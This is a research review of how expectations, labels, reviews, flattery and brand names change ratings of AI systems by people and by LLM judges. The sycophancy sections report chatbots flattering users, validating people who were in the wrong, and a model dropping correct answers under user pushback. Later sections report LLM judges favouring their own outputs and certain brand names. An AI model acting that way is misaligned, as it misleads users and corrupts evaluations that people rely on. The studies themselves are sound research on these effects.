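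### Choosing the three-star model

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Michael Klesel and Uwe Messer used star ratings instead of tier names. They offered 365 people in the United Kingdom a choice between two chatbots, both called GREGALE, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were really GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. After choosing, participants used the chatbot to plan a week's holiday for two on a budget of £2,000.

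The researchers also showed about half of the participants an energy-efficiency label, like those on European fridges, that gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B. Of the participants who saw the label, 39.3% chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% of those who didn't.

Klesel and Messer compared satisfaction only within the group that saw the energy label, where 105 people had picked the five-star model and 68 had picked the three-star one. On scales from 1 to 7, median satisfaction was 6.00 for the five-star model and 5.33 for the three-star one. Median perceived quality, which covers how accurate, correct and reliable the answers seemed, was 5.33 for the five-star model and 5.00 for the three-star one. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

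The effect sizes, 0.26 and 0.27, are calculated by ranking all the ratings. They mean that a random person who chose five stars has about a 63% chance of being more satisfied than a random person who chose three, counting ties as half. The two groups wrote a similar number of prompts, so the study found no sign that the three-star users put in less effort, although it had little power to detect a difference.

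The researchers call this a placebo effect. Everyone used the same model, so the model cannot explain the difference, but differences between the participants could. The researchers randomised who saw the energy label, but participants chose their own chatbot. Those who passed over a five-star chatbot to save energy cared more about the environment on average, and may also have been more critical of AI or less interested in it, so they might have rated any chatbot lower, including one with five stars. Comparing only people who saw the label ensures that everyone had the same information, but it does not make those who chose differently alike in other ways.

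Comparing everyone who saw the label with everyone who did not, whichever model they chose, would keep the benefit of randomisation. The label led roughly 35% of people to switch to the three-star model. If using a supposedly weaker model lowers satisfaction by 0.6 points, the labelled group as a whole should be about 0.2 points less satisfied (0.35 × 0.6). This test would still have a flaw, since a user who chose a chatbot marked F for energy may enjoy it less because of the F. Assigning the stars at random, instead of letting users choose a model, would be cleaner.

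### Preparing users for mistakes

A company may also want to lower expectations so that users aren't disappointed. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested this with a mock email inbox in which an AI highlighted sentences containing meeting requests. Earlier participants had expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers fixed its accuracy at 50%.

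Kocielnik and colleagues built two versions that made different mistakes. Over 20 emails, one missed eight meeting requests and raised two false alarms, and the other missed two and raised eight. People thought the version with more false alarms was about 13 percentage points more accurate, and they were more willing to accept it (5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale). Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that ignoring a false highlight takes a moment, while users have to add a missed request to the calendar by hand. The two versions behaved differently, so this is not an expectation effect, but it shows that researchers cannot treat two systems as identical just because they have the same accuracy score.

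Before the task, some participants saw a gauge stating that the assistant was 50% accurate, some saw worked examples of its decisions, and some got a slider to set how readily it flagged requests. Others had no preparation. Across both versions of the assistant, preparation made no reliable difference to acceptance, which averaged 5.40 with it and 5.25 without. When the researchers looked at each version separately, they found a benefit only for the one that missed requests, where acceptance was 5.23 with preparation and 4.56 without. They conclude that preparation helps when a system would otherwise disappoint. That makes sense, but the finding depends on splitting the data, and the unprepared group for this version had only 23 people.

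It is also unclear whether lower expectations were responsible. In a separate study, the accuracy people expected from the assistant was about 11 points lower among those who saw the gauge than among those who did not, so the gauge is the most direct test of the idea. But in the main experiment, the slider had the clearest benefit, while the gauge had a weaker one that was not significant by the usual standard. The researchers had fixed each version's mistakes in advance, so moving the slider probably did not affect them. Its benefit may therefore resemble that of the sham settings in social media feeds.

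### Assimilation or contrast

Morabito and colleagues found that, before using a model, people expected more of it if it had a better description, which is consistent with assimilation. If the groups still differed in the same direction at the end, assimilation also persisted through use. The fall in the oversold group's ratings does not by itself show contrast. The star-rating experiment also points towards assimilation, although participants picked their own model.

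*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) provides evidence of contrast. It studied the short phrases that designers use to convey what an AI is like, such as "empathetic ear", which Microsoft used to market its chatbot Xiaoice. Participants talked to an agent whose replies were written by a hidden human operator, who did not know which metaphor each participant had read. After using the agent, participants rated it more highly if the metaphor had suggested low competence than if it had suggested high competence. The scheduling assistant results are broadly consistent with this, since people who had read about the assistant's limits accepted its worse version more readily.

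The assimilation-contrast model could reconcile these results, because it predicts contrast only when performance is very different from what was promised. A human operator is far more capable than a metaphor for an incompetent agent suggests, and an assistant that overlooks most of the meeting requests in an inbox is visibly worse than people expect. But few people could tell from a single holiday plan whether a chatbot deserves three stars or five. Neighbouring tiers of a model family may be just as hard to tell apart on a short task, which would give the description more influence on the rating.

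This explanation fits the results after the fact, and none of these experiments set out to test it. Morabito and colleagues come closest, because some of their descriptions were one tier away from the truth and others were two. Bigger mismatches changed ratings more, with no sign of a reversal. But only 18 people read a description that was two tiers too high, so the study could easily have missed the point at which praise starts to lower ratings.

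### Why a weak description worked here

Calling a model weak lowered its ratings in Morabito and colleagues' experiment, whereas people whom Kloft and colleagues had warned about a harmful sham AI still expected it to help. But the two descriptions had effects of similar size. Participants told that the model was weak rated its intelligence about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than those given an accurate description, and the warning about the sham lowered expectations by a similar amount. The model described as weak still scored 4.79 for intelligence, above the neutral 4. The two findings differ partly because Kloft and colleagues' laboratory study had fewer people and its result narrowly missed statistical significance.

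The studies also addressed different questions. A participant can believe that an older model is less intelligent than the flagship and still expect it to be better than no help at all. Kloft and colleagues had to persuade people that an AI would make them worse at a simple task, which conflicts with most people's expectation that technology will help them. The claim that an older model is weaker than a newer one matches many chatbot users' own experience. Morabito and colleagues chose the GPT and Claude families because ordinary participants would recognise the order of their models, and they note that the effect may not carry over to less familiar ones.

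A negative description may also have more effect when the system gives real answers. Users of a sham system see only their own performance, and if they do well, they can credit the AI. With a chatbot, users read actual text, and someone who expects a weak model may take an awkward sentence or a dull suggestion as a sign of its limits. The experiments cannot confirm this, because each participant had a different conversation. Researchers would need to show the same saved answers to people who had read different descriptions, and ask them to mark the faults they noticed.

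## Praise and criticism from other people, from the user and from the machine

Users hear about AI systems from other users as well as from the companies selling them, and they write praise or complaints of their own. Chatbots also praise their users, which can affect how those users rate the chatbots. Some of the evidence on these influences comes from studies of votes on human-written comments or of 1990s computers, so it only suggests what might happen with language models.

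### Votes from strangers

On many websites, people see how others have rated something before they rate it themselves. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how much this matters on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an extra up-vote, an extra down-vote or no extra vote. Randomization was necessary because a comment with many up-votes may simply be a good one.

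The next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment that had received the extra up-vote. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 readers would have up-voted the comment anyway, about 13 would now do so. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Readers down-voted them only about as often as untouched comments, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about voting systems.

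The extra down-vote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed it with more down-votes while others corrected it with up-votes, and the two reactions cancelled out in the final ratings.

An extra vote can affect a comment's score by changing readers' opinions or by drawing in people who would not otherwise have voted. Muchnik and colleagues found that extra up-votes and extra down-votes both increased turnout. On a site where most votes are positive, higher turnout raises scores even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a comment would normally get eight up-votes and two down-votes, for a score of 6. If an extra vote of either kind draws in 50% more voters, and they vote in the same proportions, the comment gets twelve up-votes and three down-votes, for a score of 9. Including the extra vote, the final score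 is 10 if that vote was positive and 8 if it was negative, both higher than the normal 6.

Duncan Watts, a Microsoft researcher who has studied social influence, told MIT News that the difference between praise and criticism would be easier to explain if the site had a positive bias overall. Taylor reports that the proportion of up-votes also changed within particular groups of users, which suggests that some people changed their opinions and that turnout is not the whole explanation.

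Readers who think a comment's public score is unfairly low may also vote it up to correct the score, even if they find the comment mediocre. People answering a private survey about a chatbot have no public score to correct, so reading criticism could lower their ratings more than it did on the news site.

The effect also depended on the topic. Praise led to more praise under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". IT is the closest of these categories to AI products, so a few good early reviews may not raise a chatbot's rating by 25%.

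### Opinions that people see before rating an answer

Researchers could measure this effect for AI systems by showing people the same saved answers with good reviews, bad reviews or no reviews. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two related experiments with a combined sample of 1,260. The experiments used short statements to raise or lower expectations about suggestions of equal quality, then collected judgements from people and LLMs. Both judged the suggestions more favourably when expectations were higher, an assimilation effect. Morabito and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such cues raise or lower evaluations regardless of actual quality.

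The result is less informative about reviews. Sun and colleagues focus on cues such as source labels and signs of expertise, which indicate who is behind a suggestion. A review describes what somebody thought after trying the product, and people may give that more weight, or less if they suspect the review is fake. Sun and colleagues also present their finding as applying to suggestions in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how people rate an AI's answers.

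Researchers found that judgements became more distorted as the gap between expectation and actual performance grew. If ratings keep moving towards the expectation even when the gap is very large, that would be evidence against the assimilation-contrast model, which predicts that sufficiently extravagant praise lowers ratings.

The landing pages in Morabito and colleagues' experiment also summarized other people's opinions of the model. Each page scored the model's reasoning and creativity from 1 to 4, based on its rankings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors' votes determine the rankings. But the pages also showed the model's name and release year, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the name. To do that, researchers would have to change only the scores and keep the name the same.

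### When users tell the machine what they think

People may rate a computer more kindly when they enter the rating on that same computer. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had people take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then evaluated their performance and praised its own. They then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, on another computer or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, although participants denied treating the computer socially. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) cite this as evidence that people are polite to computers.

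If politeness explains the higher same-machine ratings, participants differed in what they were willing to report, and their private opinions may have been the same. The effect resembles demand characteristics, except that participants are being considerate to the machine instead of the researcher. One of the two studies had only 30 participants, about ten per group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

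Aharoni and Fridlund's own experiment suggests that people are less polite to machines than to other people. Participants tried harder to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer when they thought it was human than when they thought it was a computer. Both findings can be true, since people may be polite to a computer but politer to a person. The experiment also studied how people behaved towards an interviewer rather than how they rated a computer's work.

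Both experiments are much older than today's chatbots. A chatbot's fluent conversation could make users more polite, or daily use could make them less so. A company could test whether users are polite to its chatbot by asking a random half of them for a rating inside the conversation and the other half in a separate survey. Higher ratings inside the conversation would suggest politeness, but only if similar users answered in both places, since annoyed users may close the chat window before they are asked.

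Writing a judgement could also influence the writer's next one. For example, someone who has just listed several faults in a chatbot's work may look for more. *AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) found an effect like this in LLMs used as judges. Sid-Ali sent 75,898 requests to 11 models, presenting the same test items either alone or after a conversation containing mostly positive or mostly negative evaluations. The models' judgements moved towards the earlier ones. This is a problem for anyone who has an LLM grade many answers in one conversation, but it does not show that people do the same.

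For people, the effect could even be reversed, so that those who have just written criticism rate the next answer higher. Adaptation-level theory predicts that an ordinary answer will look good after a run of bad ones, and people usually write criticism because they have seen bad work. To separate the effect of writing criticism from that of seeing bad work, an experimenter could ask half the participants to list an answer's strengths and the other half to list its faults, then have everyone rate a new answer.

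Praise and criticism typed into a chatbot can also change its answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran published tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. In one test, the model is asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. Excluding ties, its feedback was more positive than feedback given without a remark from the user in 94.7% of comparisons when the user said they really liked the piece, and in 2.2% when the user said they really disliked it.

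In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for different ones. By the end, the model answered 59.6% of the questions correctly. It answered 81.9% correctly when instructed to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The model did almost equally well with and without these instructions on a test of general knowledge that involved no such pressure, so the gap comes mainly from the model giving in. A user who wrongly criticises a good answer may therefore get a worse one, and if they then give the conversation a low rating, the rating is partly accurate.

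### Flattery from the machine

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a cooperative task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. People responded as positively to flattery they knew was insincere as to praise they knew was sincere. But with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference larger than one standard deviation, so sincere praise could still have a considerable advantage.

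Researchers now call a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too much "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on its effects. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants across the three experiments.

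In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose disputes in which the forum's users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had not. Some participants read a reply, based on GPT-4o's, that said they were not in the wrong. Others read a reply in a similar style that used the Reddit users' arguments to say they were in the wrong. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had given it hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

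Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points in the experiments with imagined disputes and 0.46 points in the live conversations. People who received flattering replies also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again, which matters because companies train models on user approval. They were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise.

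A flattering system behaves differently from one that doesn't flatter, so flattery can be grouped with expectation effects only to the extent that the useful content of the answer stays the same. If a chatbot makes the same corrections to an essay but adds "you write beautifully", a higher rating for the corrections reflects the compliment. But if it tells the writer that a weak argument is strong, the corrections themselves are different.

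Cheng and colleagues' experiments are of the second kind, because "you did nothing wrong" and "you should apologise" are different pieces of advice. One experiment also varied whether the replies were warm and chatty or neutral. This had no reliable effect on quality ratings, so the verdict seems to have mattered more than the tone. The flattering replies, which participants preferred, were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

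It is harder to know whether participants were wrong to prefer the flattering replies. In the imagined disputes, the flattering reply was worse when judged against the forum's verdict, but the live conversations had no such standard. The researchers asked participants for ambiguous conflicts and instructed the critical chatbot to disapprove of whatever the user had done. Some participants who gave it a low rating may have been right that its advice was poor.

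Participants also described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective about equally often, so many of them probably didn't notice the flattery. In Fogg and Nass's experiment, by contrast, people knew about the flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users may like sycophancy less once they can see it, but they did not test this.

Naveed and Fain tested whether flattery changes the help people get. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, three to make it candid, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and one to leave it at its default. In one study, 198 people drafted two complaint emails, got feedback from one of these versions and revised their drafts. Another model, which was not told which version had given the feedback, then scored the emails from 0 to 5. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the average scores for the four versions differed by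 at most 0.05 points.

The tone seems to change while the help stays the same, but the study was not very sensitive. Revision improved the emails by only 0.30 points on average, and the data are compatible with a difference between the candid and default versions of up to about 0.18 points, more than half of that improvement. The ratings that Naveed and Fain report come from a separate study, in which different people discussed policy questions with the chatbot. To show that flattery raises ratings without changing the help, researchers would need to measure both ratings and help in the same task.

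### Whether criticism matters more than praise

People often assume that criticism has more influence than praise. Cheng and colleagues could not test this because they had no neutral condition for comparison. Their 0.46-point difference could come from people enjoying approval, resenting disapproval, or both. They explain that a neutral reply is hard to write because people often take it as approval.

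Other experiments do have a middle condition, though they measure different things:

| Study | Middle condition | Effect of the favourable version | Effect of the unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comment with no extra vote | Final rating 25% higher | No lasting change on average |
| Morabito and colleagues | Accurate description of the model | Expected intelligence 0.13 points higher out of 7 | Expected intelligence 0.54 points lower |
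| Naveed and Fain | Chatbot with default behaviour | No reliable gain in satisfaction from extra flattery | Satisfaction 0.64 points lower out of 5 with the candid chatbot |

Praise had the larger effect on the news site, and criticism apparently had the larger effect in the other two studies. But the difference in Morabito and colleagues' experiment may be due to chance. Given the averages and spreads they report, a gap this large would appear nearly a quarter of the time even if praise and criticism had equally large effects. On their other questionnaire, about usefulness and ease of use, praise had the larger effect (0.16 points compared with 0.09). In their middle condition, a third of the group read that their model was top tier and another third read that it was bottom tier, so that condition was not neutral.

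Naveed and Fain's result is statistically much firmer. In their discussion study, 200 people each talked to one of the four versions about three topics, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The candid version scored lower than the default on respect, satisfaction and trust. It was instructed to be respectful but also to point out problems in the user's reasoning. Participants' confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the candid version and 3.6% of those with the default, so some may have rated the candid version lower because it made them less sure of their opinions. Naveed and Fain note that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it.

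Whether this counts as criticism outweighing praise depends on the baseline. The default model was already flattering. On a test with two possible answers, it gave the one that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the candid version and about 50% for an even-handed model. If the candid version is the baseline, the same data show that moderate agreement raises satisfaction and further agreement adds nothing. Average satisfaction with the default was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for more flattery to raise it, whereas a comment's score on the news site has no maximum.

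*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies ranging from critical through neutral to extremely flattering. People recognised the more flattering replies as more sycophantic, but they trusted the AI most and thought it most competent when its validation was moderate. In most conditions, they also found the AI less warm once the flattery became heavy. Comparing only a critical reply with an approving one would miss these declines and could make flattery look more effective than it is.

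## Identical answers with different names attached

In a label swap, researchers show everyone the same answer and change only the source label, which states who or what produced it. This tests whether the label changes how people judge the answer. One group might read some advice labelled "written by a doctor" while another reads the same advice labelled "AI-generated". Any difference between the groups' average ratings, beyond chance, comes from the label.

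Other studies use texts by different authors and either hide or reveal who wrote each one. Suppose readers who don't know the authors give a human answer 60 points and an AI answer 70, while readers who do know give them 62 and 67. Revealing the authors has halved the gap by raising the human answer's score 2 points and lowering the AI answer's score 3. If readers only pick the better answer, researchers can see that the AI answer wins less often, but not whether readers thought less of it or more of the human one. Because the labels are always true, these studies also can't show how people would judge an AI answer under a human name.

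A fuller design shows texts by people and by AI each under both labels, so researchers can compare the effect of the label with the effect of the text. Many label experiments can't make this comparison because, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, all their material has the same kind of author.

### Human and AI labels

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the fuller design to study health information. They had GPT-4o answer questions that health professionals had already answered, at a similar length and format. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers, some labelled "human-authored" and some "AI-generated", and rated how much they trusted them. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels. The average ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

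| Actual author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label lowered trust by 0.13 points on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The actual author had a larger effect, with GPT-4o's answers scoring 0.23 points higher than the professionals'. GPT-4o's answers scored higher even when both were labelled correctly (3.78 against 3.67). Sun, Wu and colleagues report the effect sizes inconsistently. Their results table gives 0.23 for the label and 0.35 for the actual author, but in their text they give 0.39 for the label and describe the actual author's effect as smaller. The averages fit the table, since they also show a larger effect for the actual author.

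Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the label more often when it said "human-authored", and at the answer more often when the label said "AI-generated". This suggests that an AI label makes people read more closely, which would give them more chances to find faults. A translation study, *Human or machine?* (2026), fits this idea. Its participants scored translations labelled as AI work at 12.35 out of 15 and those labelled as human work at 13.67, and made more corrections to the AI-labelled ones.

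In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) either hid or revealed who really wrote each answer, instead of swapping the names. They paired human answers to 25 popular questions, mostly from Quora, with answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. The 846 participants chose between the two answers for up to five questions. Those who didn't know who wrote the answers picked the human one 29% of the time, compared with 33% for those who did.

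Readers still favoured the AI answers by two to one even after learning which answers were the AI's, despite the paper's title. The shift is also uncertain. Treating every choice as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 6.5 percentage points, but the true interval is wider because each person made several choices. Parshakov and colleagues found the shift statistically significant, but they grouped participants by gender in their test, which leaves at most three groups, too few for a reliable margin of error.

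Their data can't separate a bonus for human work from a penalty for AI work, and other studies have produced conflicting evidence about which is responsible. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) summarises an experiment in which revealing who made the work also narrowed AI's lead, mainly because people favoured human work, not because they disliked AI work. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026) reports the reverse for short-form content, where an AI label lowered its value compared with no label, but a "human-made" label did not raise it. One possible reason is that readers already assume a person made unlabelled content, so a human label gives them no new information.

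*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) is the largest of these experiments on a single text, with a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page made to look like BBC News. For half, the article ended with an AI icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001) and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on worry about misinformation.

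Half the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The reported figures imply that the label lowered scores by about 0.08 points in this half and 0.24 in the other. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. They collected the data in mid-2024, when many of their participants had heard little about generative AI, so the penalty may have shrunk since. But the difference between the two halves only just reached significance, and it was one of several interactions they tested.

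### A label that people believed but that changed nothing

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found no such penalty. The researchers had GPT-4o write four messages in favour of little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, with a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

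The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. According to the earlier preprint by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (95% confidence interval: 2.9 less to 0.8 more), so the AI label could have reduced the gain by almost three points. Results were almost identical with the AI label and with no label. The labels did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

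When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who had not believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. But this removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. People who doubt that an expert wrote a message may also be harder to persuade, so excluding more of them from one group could create a gap by itself.

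### What explains the difference

The results differ less than the words "an effect" and "no effect" suggest, as two more studies help to show. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered ratings of news headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labeling a headline as false lowered ratings more than three times as much. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated human-written texts that carried a person's name, a person's name "with AI assistance", or an "AI-generated" label. The table gives the differences as percentages of each scale's full range.

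| Study | What people rated | AI label compared with | Change with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Wu and colleagues | Trust in health answers | Human label | −3.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of an article | No label | −4.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Support for a policy | No label | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Change in support for a policy | Human label | −1.0 (not significant) |
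| *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* | Headlines | No label | −2.7 |
| *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* | Satisfaction with a text | Human name | −2.3 |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Neither study of policy support found a label effect. A person's opinion of basic income depends on much more than one article, whereas the label bears directly on whether to believe the article. Labels also seem to affect people's opinions of an author more reliably than their opinions of the text. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, people thought the creator less qualified when the label mentioned AI, but they found the text just as trustworthy and original. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar experiment in which people thought an adviser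 less competent after learning it was an AI, but did not change their view of the advice.

The studies still conflict on judged accuracy, where the British study found a loss and the American one did not. Sample size may explain part of the difference. If accuracy ratings in the American study had a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, it had a 75 to 90% chance of detecting a loss as large as the British one, but only a 40 to 60% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one found for headlines. The studies also made different comparisons. British readers who saw no label were shown what seemed to be a BBC page and probably assumed that a journalist had written it, while 31% of the Americans who saw no label already thought the message came from an AI. The AI labels differed too, and "an expert AI model" is more flattering than "ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

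Topic is a weaker explanation, at least for factual writing. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* covered news, travel, health and jokes, and the label's effect did not differ reliably between them. The label did not reduce trust in health texts in that study, although it did in the eye-tracking study.

Creative writing may be different, since readers may value the effort or experience behind a story. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, some of whom read the same ChatGPT poems and stories under different labels. Across all 16, *The authenticity penalty* found that ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, or 0.24 standard deviations, when the writing was attributed to AI, and the drop was significant in 14. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable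 label effect on very short stories, but it had only 254 readers in three groups. A study that size has about a one in three chance of detecting a drop of 0.24 standard deviations, so its result doesn't contradict the larger set.

Gallegos and colleagues favour an explanation based on the messages themselves, which relied on evidence and expert endorsement. They argue that such arguments are credible whoever makes them. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because all four messages were of this kind. A test would put the same labels on strong and weak arguments. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with 433 people, described in The Debrief's *AI-generated content*, in which an AI label made accurate health posts less credible and often made false ones more credible. If readers simply trusted anything by an AI less, the label should have made both kinds of post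 less credible, as it did for headlines.

Labels may also matter more when people compare texts. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that raters could not tell human and AI texts apart without labels, yet preferred those labelled "Human Generated" by a margin of over 30%. The shift among the Quora readers was far smaller, at about four points. The verdict model from the first section could explain the difference. If two answers seem worth 61 and 60 points, a label that takes two points off the first one reverses the choice. If they seem worth 70 and 60, the same label doesn't change the choice. Raters who can't tell two texts apart are in the first situation, while the Quora readers were in the second because they had a clear favourite before they saw any names.

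Seeing both kinds of label can also draw attention to the difference. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which people trusted an Airbnb host profile less when it had an AI label, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A website that labels a few posts could therefore see a larger drop in trust in those posts than one that labels nearly everything.

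Reviews of research on news suggest a small average effect that varies a good deal. Pooled results from 31 studies show a slight but statistically significant loss of credibility for news with an AI label. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), a systematic review of 47 studies, found mostly null or conditional effects on credibility and concluded that the studies were too varied to pool. These results could both be right, because small studies usually fail to detect a small effect.

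### One AI brand against another

A company choosing between chatbots also needs to know whether people rate the same answer differently when it is labelled ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Almost no published research tests this on people. Morabito and colleagues' landing pages differed in more than the model's name, and the British survey compared the ChatGPT label only with no label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their effect may reflect attitudes to ChatGPT in particular, and recommend comparing the ChatGPT label with a generic AI label.

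A brand swap would need at least four versions of each saved answer: two with different brand names, one with a plain "AI-generated" label and one with no label. Without the plain label, researchers could not separate dislike of a brand from dislike of AI. They would also need many participants. If swapping "human" for "AI" moves a rating by three or four points out of 100, swapping one AI company for another may well move it by less. Detecting a two-point difference, with a standard deviation of 20, would take about 1,600 people per version if each person rates one answer.

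### Language models as judges

Developers often have a language model grade answers because it is cheaper than paying people. A model's training text contains many opinions about people, machines and AI companies, which may affect how it grades answers attributed to them. Sun, Wu and colleagues repeated their health experiment with eight models as judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight gave the same answer a higher trust score when it was labelled as human, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Like the human readers, the models scored GPT-4o's answers above the professionals'.

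The researchers also examined the internal workings of several open models. These models gave more attention weight per word to the label than to the answer, especially when the label was human. But a meaningless placeholder label received the most weight, so attention weight is a poor guide to how much a label affects the score.

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) tested brand swaps on machine judges in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a short blog post for ten titles. All three models then chose the best post for each title and scored every post, first without names, then with true names, then with two sets of false ones. The name "Claude" tended to raise a post's results and the name "Gemini" to lower them, whichever model had written it. False names moved preference scores by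 up to 50 percentage points and quality scores by up to 12.

| Name on Claude's posts | Name on ChatGPT's posts | Name on Gemini's posts | Claude's votes for its own posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 46.7% |
| Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | 54.2% |
| Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT | 18.5% |

In the third row, Claude still mostly chose the posts it had written, even though they carried ChatGPT's name and Gemini's posts carried Claude's, so a preference for its own name doesn't explain these votes. In the last row, Claude's posts took on an unpopular name at the same time as a rival's posts took on a popular one, and either change could have caused the drop. The experiment used only ten titles, so the exact percentages may not hold for other writing.

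Votes moved much more than scores, as the verdict model predicts for posts of similar quality. Other experiments on machine judges fit the same pattern. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), telling models that a statement came from "a person" or "an LLM" moved their agreement scores by less than 1%, and not always in the same direction. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), by contrast, five models chose between two summaries by the same language model, one of them falsely labelled as the work of an older kind of system. The labels shifted between 29 and 51% of the probability towards the choice they favoured. The shift rose to as much as 71% with a prompt designed to make the judges reason in steps.

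Telling a model which model it is can also change its judgements. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a model told it was Gemini rated a job candidate who praised Gemini slightly above one who praised Claude (4.89 against 4.79). When told it was Claude, it rated the candidate who praised Claude higher (4.87 against 4.81). *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models score identical research proposals labelled as their own work or another model's. The label changed the scores, but the true author made no significant difference.

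*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. To measure self-preference, the researchers subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. Without names, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. On a subset of 200 questions, the gap was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. Showing the names therefore slightly reduced self-preference, and hiding them would do little to prevent it.

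But the names in this experiment were always true. A model may already favour its own answer because of the answer's style or evidence, in which case attaching the model's real name has little further effect. Only a false name can counteract the effect of those features.

The measure also cancels out any label effect that all the judges share. Suppose the other judges rank a Claude answer fourth on average and Claude ranks it third, a self-preference of one place. If the name "Claude" then moves the answer up one place with every judge, the ranks become third and second, and self-preference is still one place. Saraf and colleagues found that label effects were largely shared in this way, and even Gemini marked down posts that carried its name. The medical experiment shows that judges can favour their own work without seeing names, but not whether a well-regarded name raises an answer's rank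 with every judge. To test this, Ansari and colleagues could swap the names among the eight answers and compare the ranks.

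## Blind votes on models that never changed

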